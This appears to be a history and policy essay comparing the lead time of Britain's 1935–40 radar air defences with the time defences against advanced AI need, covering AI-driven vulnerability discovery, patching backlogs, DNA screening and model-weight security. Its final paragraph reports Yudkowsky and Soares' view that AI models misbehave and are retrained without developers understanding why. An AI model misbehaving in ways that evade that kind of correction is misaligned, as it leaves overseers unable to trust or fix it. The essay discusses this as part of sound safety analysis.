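The new stations and the Beaufighters explain only part of the increase. The weather improved, and single-seat fighters without radar made some of the claims on moonlit nights. Crews had also learned to use the equipment. One of Larnder's scientists, E. J. Smith, qualified as a radar operator and flew on operations, and his section wrote the manuals for each new version of the set. Anti-Aircraft Command had 1,691 heavy guns by May, up from 1,200 the previous July.

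The Physics World review asks why nobody foresaw that night defence would need inland radar coverage. Tizard had warned Dowding in 1936 that success by day would drive the enemy to bomb at night, and his warning prompted work on a radar for fighters. Much less thought went into how a controller would bring a fighter close enough to use its radar. That gap lasted through the autumn and winter of 1940, when the bombing of British cities was heaviest.

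Even in May 1941 the night defences destroyed only a few per cent of the attacking bombers. The last great raid on London was on the night of 10 May. The Luftwaffe then moved most of its bombers east for the invasion of the Soviet Union, before the RAF could find out whether German losses would have ended the raids.

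## Why the head start was long enough

Britain's air defences were ready for daylight raids in the summer of 1940, 64 months after the Daventry test. The table shows how long the main stages took. It dates the start of the Battle of Britain to 10 July 1940, as British accounts usually do.

| From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal for the Tizard Committee, November 1934 | Outbreak of war, September 1939 | 58 |
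| Daventry test, February 1935 | Outbreak of war | 54 |
| Daventry test | Battle of Britain, July 1940 | 64 |
| Order for five stations, December 1935 | Their continuous watch, September 1938 | 33 (8 planned) |
| Order for Hurricanes and Spitfires, June 1936 | Outbreak of war | 39 |
| First interception trial, August 1936 | Last peacetime exercise, August 1939 | 36 |
| Approval of the full chain, August 1937 | Outbreak of war | 25 |
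| Munich agreement, September 1938 | Outbreak of war | 11 |

On 13 April 1935, less than seven weeks after the test, the ministry agreed to provide the first £12,300, according to AirVectors, an aviation history website. But the first five stations took four times as long as planned and were finished two years late, because their design kept changing and the towers were delayed.

The Air Ministry made up much of the delay by ordering the other fifteen stations before the first five worked. If it had waited until all five ran together in August 1938, and the rest had then taken 25 months, the last stations would have opened in September 1940, in the middle of the battle. The ministry itself thought that if it waited, the chain would be finished in the spring of 1940 at the earliest. Ordering early therefore gained at least six months and perhaps a year, which was most or all of the ten months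 between the chain's completion and the start of the battle.

The RAF needed those ten months. *Chain Home (AMES Type 1) Radar Stations* lists 30 Chain Home Low stations in July 1940, and there had been none when war broke out. Fighter Command also had time to work on the faults that had led its pilots to shoot down two of their own aircraft in the first week of the war. In the 54 months before the war, Britain had time to build the main stations but hardly enough to make the whole system dependable.

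### Germany and the United States

Other countries started on radar as early as Britain did, though Britain's success is usually credited to its early start. German engineers were detecting ships by radio echo in 1934. That December, Robert Page of the US Naval Research Laboratory detected an aircraft with radio pulses, two months before Britain's Daventry experiment. By 1939 Germany had Freya, an early-warning radar with a wavelength of about 2.4 metres. Freya could not measure height, but its aerial turned, its beam was much narrower than Chain Home's, and crews could move it.

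Germany had no national system for combining radar reports and using them to direct fighters. On 18 December 1939 a Freya radar on the North Sea coast detected British Wellington bombers about 70 miles out, but the warning was slow to reach the fighter units. The fighters still shot down twelve of the twenty-two bombers, but one small formation flying in clear weather without an escort was an easy case. The British had designed their network to handle several large raids at once.

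German officers seem not to have noticed what they lacked. *The Easy War*, a chapter of a history of the Luftwaffe, says that in May 1939 the intelligence section of the Luftwaffe's general staff reported that only Germany had a complete conception of both offensive and defensive air war. The section's study of the RAF on 16 July 1940 underrated the Hurricane and Spitfire and did not mention Britain's radar-controlled defences.

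This comparison is imperfect evidence about lead time, because Germany expected to fight short wars on other countries' territory and so had less reason than Britain to spend money on defending its own cities. It might have built a similar system in 54 months if it had wanted one. The German case does show that good radar sets did not lead to a control system by themselves.

The American case is a closer comparison, because by late 1941 American officers had known about British methods for more than a year. On 7 December two radar operators on Oahu detected the Japanese aircraft more than 130 miles out, about fifty minutes before the first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor. They telephoned the information centre, where the officer on duty assumed they had seen American bombers due that morning. On 15 August 1940 the RAF had only about 27 minutes' warning of the raid from Norway, but several squadrons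 met it.

### What Britain inherited

The British fighters that met that raid were part of an organisation whose outline dated from 1917. Scholars disagree about how much this earlier work contributed to Britain's air defence, and Alexander sets out the main positions. The political scientist Barry Posen argues that armed forces naturally prefer to attack, so civilian ministers had to impose defence on the RAF, which had done almost nothing useful about it before 1934. Stephen Rosen, also a political scientist, argues that the RAF's own leaders had supported air defence since 1923. The historian John Ferris thinks the preparation was so thorough that the Battle of Britain was an easy victory.

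Alexander sides mostly with Rosen and Ferris, and he has good evidence that the work was continuous. Research on the radio direction finding that became pip-squeak began in 1928. Warrant Officer R. M. Woodley, who had run the main fighter operations room since at least 1931, worked with the Bawdsey scientist Edmund Dixon in 1937 on procedures for using radar plots. Tizard visited Sir Robert Brooke-Popham, the commander of the home defences, in October 1934 to discuss "electrical" methods of warning, before his committee existed. The committee held its second meeting at Brooke-Popham's headquarters, five days before the Daventry test. So the scientists could learn what the air defenders needed before anyone had shown that radar would work.

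An internal RAF history of 1943 called Fighter Command "the fortunate legatee of ten-years' experience of air defence" but added that economy had made the legacy regrettably small. The physical legacy was indeed small. Even in the spring of 1939, only about two-thirds of the planned Observer Corps groups were ready. The RAF had mostly inherited a design, in which one commander followed every raid on one map, and people who had practised using it in summer exercises. Both cost far less to keep than squadrons. On this view, Britain had a head start of 54 months on radar and 22 years on the organisation that used it.

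Ferris's "walk-over" is an overstatement. The inherited network could not give enough warning of modern bombers, even with sound mirrors, and in the daylight battle of 15 September 1940 the two sides lost aircraft at nearly the same rate. Still, Ferris's account fits the evidence better than Posen's, because the scientists of 1935 found sectors, telephone lines and operations rooms already in use.

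Zimmerman, in *Information and the Air Defence Revolution, 1917–40*, also traces the system to the First World War. He emphasises information and the work of making contradictory radar reports usable. The Air Ministry was planning that work before the government ordered any stations, and this explains the contrast with Germany and the United States better than an early start on radar does. But the filter room came only in 1937, so the RAF had about two years to practise using it before the war.

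The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World’s First Integrated Air Defense System* gives more credit to changes in the late 1930s. It names three causes: the reorganisation that created Fighter Command in 1936, the shift to a defensive strategy under Sir Thomas Inskip, and the partnership of Tizard and Dowding. The first two probably came too late to be origins of the system. The government ordered the first five stations seven months before Fighter Command existed, and the Treasury approved the rest of the chain four months before the Cabinet accepted Inskip's argument. Inskip's review had more influence on how many fighters would be available to use the warning.

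A political decision in 1934 probably mattered more. Neville Chamberlain, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, rewrote the government's first rearmament programme. According to Alexander, Chamberlain cut its total cost by 30 per cent, the Navy's share by 60 per cent and the Army's by half, and nearly doubled the RAF's. Much of the new money was for bombers, but the government had made the air threat its first defence priority by the time the scientists had something to offer.

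Judkins compares Britain's daytime air defence, which worked, with its night defence, which failed. He finds that new equipment was useful only when training, organisation, doctrine, staffing and supply advanced with it. This happened by day, but at night the RAF lacked accurate ground radar, well-chosen and well-trained crews, and enough maintenance staff and test gear. The comparison is unusually informative because the same country and scientists built both defences in the same years. It isn't conclusive, because finding a bomber in the dark was also a harder technical problem.

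The RAF's daytime defences also developed unevenly. Judkins finds that some important radar stations on the south coast performed below their best in 1940 for trivial reasons. Alexander notes that Fighter Command had set up a committee and an experimental unit to study air fighting, yet its squadrons entered the battle in rigid formations designed for two-gun fighters. The squadrons had excellent warning and good aircraft, but their tactics were worse than the Germans'.

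### The enemy's part

Britain also benefited from the Luftwaffe's weaknesses. The Luftwaffe had prepared mainly to fight alongside the German army, and *The Easy War* argues that Germany was not capable of the task it faced in the summer of 1940. The Messerschmitt 109, the only German fighter that could match a Spitfire, had so little range that it could protect bombers only over southern England. The Luftwaffe had successfully tested extra fuel tanks in Spain that added about 125 miles, but it had none ready for use in 1940.

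The campaign in France and the Low Countries had also weakened the German bomber force. The Luftwaffe had increased its bombers from 1,180 in September 1939 to 1,726 in early April 1940. It then lost 521 in the western campaign, almost as many as it had added, although factories replaced some of them. Its staff still expected to defeat Fighter Command in southern England in four days, and to destroy the rest of the RAF and the British aircraft industry in another four weeks.

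Britain had ten months between the outbreak of war and the battle partly because of the weather. In October 1939 Hitler ordered an immediate offensive in the west. One of its main aims was to capture territory in the Netherlands, Belgium and northern France from which to wage an air and sea war against Britain. His generals objected that their troops were not ready, and a severe winter forced repeated postponements. In January 1940 an aircraft carrying the plans crash-landed in Belgium, and the Germans later adopted a different plan.

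If the autumn offensive had succeeded, German bombers might have reached airfields near the Channel that winter, when the first Chain Home Low stations were just opening. Its success was doubtful. *The Easy War* agrees with the generals that the army needed the winter to train, and the Luftwaffe would have had fewer bombers. But the British did not control the delay of the offensive, and in September 1939 they had no reason to count on it.

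Britain also had bad luck. Brooke-Popham's committee of 1934–35 had planned for a war with France as an ally and with German aircraft based no closer than the Low Countries. France's collapse put German fighters within reach of London and made the Battle of Britain possible. Alexander points out that Britain's own strategy had contributed to the collapse, because spending on home defence had left little money for an army to support France.

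### If war had come in September 1938

We can test the lead time against the Munich crisis, when Britain nearly went to war 43 months after Daventry instead of 54. The table compares September 1938 with September 1939, using figures mostly from *The Eve of the War*.

| | September 1938 | September 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain Home stations | 5, plus emergency sets | 20 |
| Fighter squadrons ready to mobilise | 29 | 39 |
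| Squadrons with Hurricanes or Spitfires | 5 | 26 |
| Those fighters, at twelve per squadron | 60 | 312 |
| Heavy anti-aircraft guns | About 420 | 695 |
| Balloons over London | 142 | 444 |
| Main filter room | About to move from Bawdsey | At Stanmore for ten months |

The fourth row assumes that each squadron went into action with twelve aircraft, the normal maximum. The gun figure for 1938 is a third of the 1,264 in the 1937 plan, because the official history gives only the fraction. Some of those guns did not work. With the five Gladiator squadrons added, Fighter Command could have sent up about 120 aircraft with a fair chance against bombers to defend the whole country.

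The control system was in a similar state, and the fighters had much poorer radios than they would have in 1940. The filter room began moving to Stanmore in the week of the Munich agreement, so if war had come then, its staff would have had to work either in an unfinished room or in one beside a radar mast on the Suffolk coast. The five working stations covered the approaches to London, but a raid on the Humber or the Tyne would have met little more than an emergency radar and the Observer Corps.

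Nobody disputes that these defences were weak. Crossland's *Britain's Air Defences and the Munich Crisis* argues that Britain was unprepared in the air, and quotes an Air Ministry report that every RAF command was then "at a transitional stage of expansion". Air Marshal Sir Robert Saundby gave a bleaker account in 1953. According to *Britain's 1939 Defences*, a New Zealand Press Association report, he said Britain had two or three Hurricane squadrons and no working radar station at the time of Munich. Saundby had been at the Air Ministry before the war, but he was speaking fifteen years later, and the official history is the better guide because it was written from government records.

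Whether the weakness mattered is disputed. Murray (2014), a historian of the Luftwaffe, argues that it did not, because Germany could not have struck Britain effectively. The official history counts 1,040 serviceable German bombers on 26 September 1938, but only 744 bomber crews were fully trained. That summer barely half of the Luftwaffe's aircraft had been fit to fly, and it raised the proportion by cutting back flying and training. Its bombers would have had to fly from Germany, too far for single-engined fighters to escort them, and many would have been needed over Czechoslovakia. An officer of the air fleet that would have attacked Britain expected to inflict only pinpricks.

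Murray criticises historians who compare Britain's defences of 1938 with Germany's forces of 1940. At the time of Munich, Germany had three armoured divisions, all with light tanks. It used ten against France in May 1940, three of them with captured Czech tanks. Murray doubts that the 1938 force could have beaten France. If the attack on France had failed, the Luftwaffe would have had no airfields on the Channel, and Fighter Command would never have faced the attack it was building up to meet.

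That argument seems persuasive on the physical danger from bombing, which British planners had greatly overestimated. It is less so on the wider war, because it depends on the French holding out, and Murray himself expects they would have done little to attack Germany while it was fighting the Czechs. It also barely addresses morale. Londoners were digging trenches and collecting gas masks that week, after years of warnings that air raids would end civilised life. Nobody can know how they or their government would have reacted even to light bombing.

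The eleven months after Munich greatly improved Britain's air defences, but they may still have left Britain worse off in the war as a whole. Little of the improvement came from what the government did in those months. Murray points out that the Cabinet only extended the contracts for Hurricanes and Spitfires from two years to three and did not order faster production. According to the official history, the crisis did bring new energy to the factories, but in both accounts manufacturers were already building fighters faster than the government had required. The aircraft had been ordered in 1936 and the radar stations approved in 1937. The eleven months would have added far less if ministers had placed those orders only after Munich.

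### How far the time explains the result

The comparison between 1938 and 1939 is the best evidence that Britain needed its long lead time. After 43 months it had a quarter of the planned stations and a fifth of the modern fighter squadrons that it would have after 54 months. More money could have bought some parts sooner. The emergency stations of 1938 showed that Britain could set up a rough warning system much faster than a permanent chain. But people had to learn to work together, and the yearly exercises that tested them included radar only three times before the war.

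Time alone was not enough. Germany and the United States had radar for about as long as Britain without building a comparable system, and Britain's night defences failed even though it had as long to prepare them as its day defences.

We cannot tell from the British case whether 64 months would have been enough against another opponent. It is a single case, and people study it largely because it ended well. The defenders had a sea in front of them and an organisation they had practised for years. The enemy's fighters lacked range, and its commanders stopped bombing the radar stations within a week.

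Even the size of Britain's margin is unknown. *The Easy War* points out that Fighter Command could have withdrawn its squadrons north of London, beyond the Messerschmitt 109's range, and brought them back when the invasion fleet sailed. Dowding never had to do this, so the battle did not show how much more pressure his defences could have withstood, or how much later they could have been ready and still won.

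## How much lead time defences against AI have, and how much they need

Britain had 54 months between the Daventry test and the outbreak of war, and its air defences needed nearly all of them. Some researchers now ask how much lead time defences against advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have, and how much they need. They worry that AI models will find and exploit flaws in software faster than anyone can fix them, or help somebody make a biological weapon. Part of the response they propose is hardening, which means making society's systems harder to damage, whoever or whatever attacks them. Some defences take longer to build than others, and the time available depends on the threat they have to meet.

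In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) write that governments and companies can reduce the danger from AI by controlling which systems exist and who may use them, or by taking the spread of AI as given and reducing the harm it does, which they call adaptation. They expect the controls to weaken as AI gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another firm offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

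Repairing software and screening orders for synthetic DNA are forms of adaptation. Protecting AI models from theft is a control, but it matters here because it affects how much time the other defences get.

### Repairing software

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and a patch corrects it. Someone has to find and confirm the flaw, the software's maintainers have to write a patch, and every user has to install it. Finding flaws used to be the slow step.

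In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave about fifty organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from that May, says more than ten thousand serious flaws were found in the first month. It concludes that software security is now limited by how fast people can check, report and patch the flaws.

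Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) lists these totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The outside firms have reviewed about 900 findings a month since April. Anthropic sent another 3,225 to maintainers without this check, which leaves roughly 28,000 to review. At the same pace, the firms would need 31 months to finish, even if the models found nothing more.

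The maintainers are also short of time. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and 680 projects received the 5,087 reports, about seven and a half each. A project with that many would need about fifteen weeks to fix them one at a time. This is a rough estimate because many reports concern minor flaws and some projects received far more than others. Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

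Companies that repair their own code move much faster. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

Critics dispute how much the open-source search has achieved. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, fifteen of them since September, while Anthropic counts 629. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German website KIberblick, explains that VulnCheck used the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, whereas Anthropic's figure includes flaws that maintainers patched without replying to the report. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft repaired quietly in their own products. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and so has an interest in a gloomy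 reading, but even by Anthropic's count, maintainers have patched only 12 per cent of the flaws it reported.

Some of the backlog may not need repair. Anthropic's figure of 94.2 per cent genuine flaws applies only to findings that the outside firms reviewed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, spent hours in May on five flaws described as confirmed and ended up with one, of low severity. According to VulnCheck, the curl project later rejected 19 of 34 published reports. A large share of the 38,000 could therefore be duplicates, trivial or wrong, but somebody has to check each one.

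### Getting the patches installed

A patch protects only the computers that have received it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises an annual study of security breaches covering 13,000 organisations. The organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of those that attackers were already using, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. These figures predate the surge in AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities, so AI cannot explain the decline.

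Old software is one obstacle, because many companies run versions of a program or library that its developers no longer update, and installing the newest version might break something else. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a programme in which IBM and Red Hat rewrite each fix to suit the older version a customer still uses, and have repaired more than 400 previously unknown flaws this way. Companies outside the programme have to wait for the public release and then upgrade.

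The delay has become more dangerous because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026), writing for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities, considers it reasonable to assume that attackers need no time to turn a patch into an attack. Project Zero used to give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, and 30 more for users to install the fix. On 13 November 2026 it abolished the extra 30 days. The 90-day window falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

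So manufacturers have just under fourteen months to learn to patch three times as fast. Project Zero asked the companies it reports to most often, and they warned that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users to unfixed flaws. Some manufacturers might also decide they could never meet it and stop trying. The final window has to cover both writing the patch and installing it, and in Verizon's data the median organisation took longer than that to finish patching flaws that were already public and under attack.

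ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Anthropic is shortening its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects that maintainers under this pressure will eventually "burn out and give up". The companies reply that flaws no longer stay secret for 90 days, because if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too. VulnCheck's figures support this, with Anthropic's ledger listing two duplicate findings in September and more than 1,600 in November, although some of that jump may come from better record-keeping.

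### Rewriting it

Patching removes one flaw at a time. Most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic has published are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes computer memory that it should not. Newer programming languages, such as Rust, prevent most such errors automatically, so rewriting old programs in them would remove thousands of flaws that nobody has found yet.

Rust, a memory-safe programming language, had its first stable release in 2015. Google began moving new code for its Android phone system into memory-safe languages around 2019, and reported that memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities that year to 24 per cent in 2024. It did this mainly by changing how programmers wrote new code, and left much of the old code alone. This took five years at a rich company that controls its own software. A water utility can't do the same with control software bought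 from a supplier that has since closed.

AI could shorten the work of rewriting programs, since the models that find flaws can also write code. But people still have to test a rewritten program against everything that depends on it, and the shortage of people that delays patches would also delay that testing.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order DNA of any sequence from companies that synthesise it. Someone with the right skills could use it to build a dangerous virus without obtaining a sample. To prevent this, a supplier compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is.

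Screening is an old method by the standards of this field. A group of the largest suppliers agreed to screen their orders in 2009, and the US government published voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, starting in April 2025. Within days of that start date, a new executive order required officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days. The deadline passed in August 2025 without a replacement.

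Sixteen years after the main suppliers began screening, the United States still relied mostly on their goodwill. The technique existed, but a supplier that screens pays for staff and software and may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a would-be attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA. The last few suppliers to start screening therefore matter more than the first fifty, and voluntary schemes have no good way to reach them.

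Better screening would also catch an attacker who used no AI, so it would still be useful if the forecasts of AI's abilities turned out wrong.

### Protecting the models

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer and can remove the developer's restrictions. Bernardi and colleagues note that the weights of Meta's Llama model appeared on the internet a week after Meta offered them to researchers on request.

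The most detailed timetable for preventing theft comes from a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. It sets out five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the most capable states at full effort. Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could reach the top level at the time, and that doing so would take at least five years and help from national security agencies. Five years is slightly longer than the time Britain had between the Daventry experiment and the start of the war.

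In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger security for its most capable model, aimed mainly at criminals and other attackers without state backing. It did not claim that this would keep out the most sophisticated attackers. The measures also protect only Anthropic's models, and a thief who fails at one company can try another, since several companies in more than one country work close to the frontier.

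### How long before everyone has the models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and alter these open-weight models. The best of them lag behind the best closed models, which companies run on their own computers and can monitor. This lag roughly measures how long only a few companies have a dangerous ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the lag was four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated it at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

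Another measure is how fast the best models are improving. OpenAI grades its models' cyber abilities. "High" means roughly that a model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" that it could find and use unknown flaws in many strongly defended systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High on 5 February 2026 and named its first Critical model on 1 September, just under seven months later. The February label was a precaution, so the model may not have reached that level, in which case the true interval between the two levels was shorter.

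| Event | Date | Open-weight equivalent, 4 to 7 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | August to November 2026 |
| OpenAI names its first Critical model | 1 September 2026 | January to April 2027 |

The dates in the last column are extrapolations, and an average gap may not hold for a particular model. Outside testers described Mythos Preview as a big step beyond earlier models, so its rivals might need longer to match it, though theft of the model would close the gap at once.

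Fixing one flaw ordinarily takes 57 days, with two weeks to write the patch and 43 days to install it, which fits inside four months. But that total leaves out the wait for somebody to review the finding, and the slowest organisations take much longer than the 43-day median to install a patch. If the extrapolation is right, open-weight models with Critical abilities will arrive nine to twelve months before Project Zero's 30-day window does.

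### What restricted release buys

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public because it believed that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In a restricted release, the developer first gives access to organisations whose software many others depend on, so that they can use the model to find and repair flaws. By the time an equally capable model is widely available, including to attackers, the easiest and most damaging attacks should no longer work.

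The developer decides when the head start begins, but can't control when a rival publishes something similar and ends it. The head start also helps more with finding flaws and writing patches, which partners can do in private, than with installing the patches. Partners must publish the patches before anyone can install them, and attackers can then study them even without Mythos Preview.

Some evidence suggests that defenders are ahead for now. *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, a November 2026 editorial in the Times Leader, credits the project with more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. It also cites a Google report that hackers had used only about 0.2 per cent of the flaws disclosed in the first half of the year. VulnCheck found that attackers had used two of the 442 vulnerabilities it traces to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic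 exaggerated the danger.

Exploitation may be low because the partners fixed the flaws in time, or because the flaws were never much use to attackers, as VulnCheck suspects. Or attackers may not need new flaws yet, because organisations leave three-quarters of the flaws already known to be exploited at least partly unfixed. If so, low exploitation is not evidence that repairs are keeping up, and exploitation could rise quickly once AI makes obscure systems easy to attack.

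The group of fifty partners also leaves out most of the world's organisations. A bank with a security department can use the extra months, but a school or a small hospital mostly has to wait for its suppliers and then find someone to install what they send.

### Counting back 54 months

If defences against AI took as long to build as the British radar chain, when the work would have to start depends mostly on the forecast used. The last column below uses 25 months, the time between the Treasury's approval of the full chain in 1937 and the outbreak of war.

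| Forecast | Expected date | 54 months earlier | 25 months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, earlier estimate | Mid-2028 | Late 2023 | Mid-2026 |
| Automated coder, later estimate | Mid-2030 | Late 2025 | Mid-2028 |
| General AI, median expert | 2050 | Mid-2040s | About 2048 |

The first two rows come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in April 2026. It defines an automated coder as a system that could do all the programming work at a leading AI company. The third row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026. Its experts were asked to imagine a system that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to assume that it arrives before 2100. A company could have an automated coder years before anyone built the second kind of system, so the forecasts can differ by twenty years and still agree on some points.

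Neither forecast gives the date when software defences will first be tested, which has probably passed. Counting back 54 months from OpenAI's first Critical model gives March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The forecasts are more relevant to later dangers, such as systems that speed up AI research. It is uncertain whether hardening could work at all against a system that was improving itself.

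The 54 months also include inventing the technology, since nobody had built a radar station in February 1935. DNA screening and memory-safe languages already exist, so the 25-month column is the fairer comparison for them. If the earlier forecast for an automated coder is right, a full programme needed approval by the middle of 2026. If the later one is right, there is still more than a year to approve it. Protecting weights against the strongest states belongs in the 54-month column, because part of it still has to be invented.

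Even 25 months may be too little time to build defences against AI. One ministry placed the orders for Chain Home in 1937, and twenty stations were enough to complete it. Software repair has no such list of sites, and the systems that need repair belong to millions of owners.

A defence begun in November 2026 that took 54 months would be ready in May 2031. That is after both dates for an automated coder and about nineteen years before the experts' date for general AI. Because the date is uncertain, measures that would be useful regardless of it are more attractive. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper by Jackson (2026), makes a related case to countries that care more about competition than safety. Jackson argues that AI will cause frequent accidents, and that a country that handles them cheaply could overtake one that reached advanced AI first. His scenarios are hypothetical,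 but they give a finance ministry a reason to fund defences early that does not depend on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

### Buying time or building resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that resilience should come first. They compare attempts to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands with nuclear nonproliferation, which worked, to the extent that it did, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since its core techniques are public and open-weight models are at most a few months behind the leading models.

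Advanced chips seem to be the closest AI equivalent to uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan accept export controls on chips as a modest way to keep a national lead, but think they do little to stop a dangerous ability from spreading once somebody has published a model that has it. To contain it for longer, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, license new releases and keep tightening the rules as training got cheaper. A single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could then undo all these restrictions, leaving a society that had relied on them with few other defences.

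Defenders also have a precedent in fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have found flaws faster than any human for years, and anyone can download them. They helped defenders more than attackers because defenders knew their own systems better. But the essay notes that teenagers could bring down major shopping sites in the internet's early years, and it predicts that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk this time.

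The strongest reply draws on the authors' own work on the economy. They expect AI to change jobs slowly, because organisations have to build products, rearrange their work and satisfy regulators before a new ability makes much difference. They concede that an attacker can skip these steps. But a hospital that installs patches faster, or a supplier that starts to screen its orders, is an organisation adopting something new, so defenders face the same delays. If nonproliferation gains only months while resilience takes years to build, putting resilience first still leaves a long period with neither in place.

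Past adaptation was slow too. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by a member of Bernardi's group, uses road safety as its example of success. Complaints about dangerous cars peaked in 1965, and road deaths began to fall around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving all helped. By then, cars had been killing people for more than half a century. The essay names the pace of AI as the main difference.

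The two camps overlap in practice. Kapoor and Narayanan support testing models before release if it gives defenders time to prepare, and Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls. They still disagree about how much restriction a few months' delay would justify. A few months help a browser maker a good deal, because it can fix hundreds of flaws in one release, but they do much less for a hospital that will still be running the old version next year. Delay also does more good if someone uses the time to prepare, and sceptics about government have evidence for their doubts. The main federal effort that Kapoor and Narayanan cite is a letter in which members of Congress recommend better coordination on cyber risks.

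## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Several writers have drawn lessons about artificial intelligence from Britain's wartime defences, usually that it needs to be adopted. In the blog post *80 years on from the Battle of Britain* (2020), the British armed forces' Cyber and Specialist Operations Command held up the Dowding system as a model for gathering information from every source and getting it quickly to commanders. It concluded that Britain must embrace AI to do the same today. A reader commented that the system had also needed good leaders, who understood that filtering took time and allowed for it.

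Anne Keast-Butler, who runs the British intelligence agency GCHQ, came closer to the subject of lead time in a May 2026 speech, which ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026) reprints in full. She described letters from January 1939 in which GCHQ's first director, Alastair Denniston, asked a Cambridge college to name its best talent, months before the war began. She presented his foresight as a lesson for a country that now has to defend its computers against AI.

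Two other writers have looked to the same period because they worry about AI itself. An article in The Spectator Australia about the risk of human extinction praises a 1924 essay by Churchill on future weapons as the kind of foresight that British governments have lost. Dominic Cummings, once Boris Johnson's chief adviser, searches a wartime scientist's memoir for lessons, including some for AI companies, in *People, ideas, machines VII*. He admires how the Tizard Committee heard of radar, arranged a test and saw it succeed within weeks.

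None of them addresses what the time it took to build Chain Home implies for defences against AI. A far from exhaustive search found nobody who had, so the comparison here is new and no critic has tested it yet.

### What carries over

Two studies present the radar chain as a lesson for policymakers, though neither mentions AI. Lynch (2019), in *The Chain Home Early Warning Radar System*, thinks the chain might not have been ready for the Battle of Britain if the government had been slower to see the problem, start research or begin building. Cortes (2026), in *The Strategy of the Boffins*, stresses that the RAF started without knowing when the next war would come. Churchill likewise said that the fighters would have been useless without a control system "devised and built before the war", as quoted by the defence think tank RUSI in *Force Integration in 1940*.

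Starting early makes sense for AI too, but the danger is less certain. When the Tizard Committee first met, Hitler had been in power for two years and Germany was rearming, so the doubt was mostly about when war would come. With AI, experts also disagree about whether the worst danger is real. This disagreement makes it harder to raise money early, and it favours defences that would be worth having against ordinary criminals even if the worst danger is not real.

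Chain Home's reliance on existing parts and imperfect equipment also has a close equivalent in defences against AI, because much of the proposed hardening is just as unglamorous. George Franco, a retired US Army officer, suggests in Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) that power stations, pipelines and hospitals copy the army's rule of having three backups for every essential system. He thinks the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted fuel supplies to the American east coast, did so much damage partly because the company had not planned properly for shutting down and restarting by hand. Writing and practising such a plan requires no new technology.

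The third similarity is the value of exercises. The RAF used the trials at Biggin Hill and the yearly air exercises to find problems while mistakes still did little harm, and AI companies test their models for the same reason. But the RAF's engineers understood their equipment, so they could usually find out why something had failed, as they did with the radar fault behind the Battle of Barking Creek.

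Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that AI companies can learn from failures as the RAF did. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that an AI far more capable than any human would probably kill everyone. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, contrasts AI with the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component, traced the probable causes to details such as worn insulation on a wire, and later landed six crews on the moon. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning what went wrong inside it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, tests of AI models reveal failures, as the RAF's exercises did, but developers learn much less from them about how to prevent those failures.

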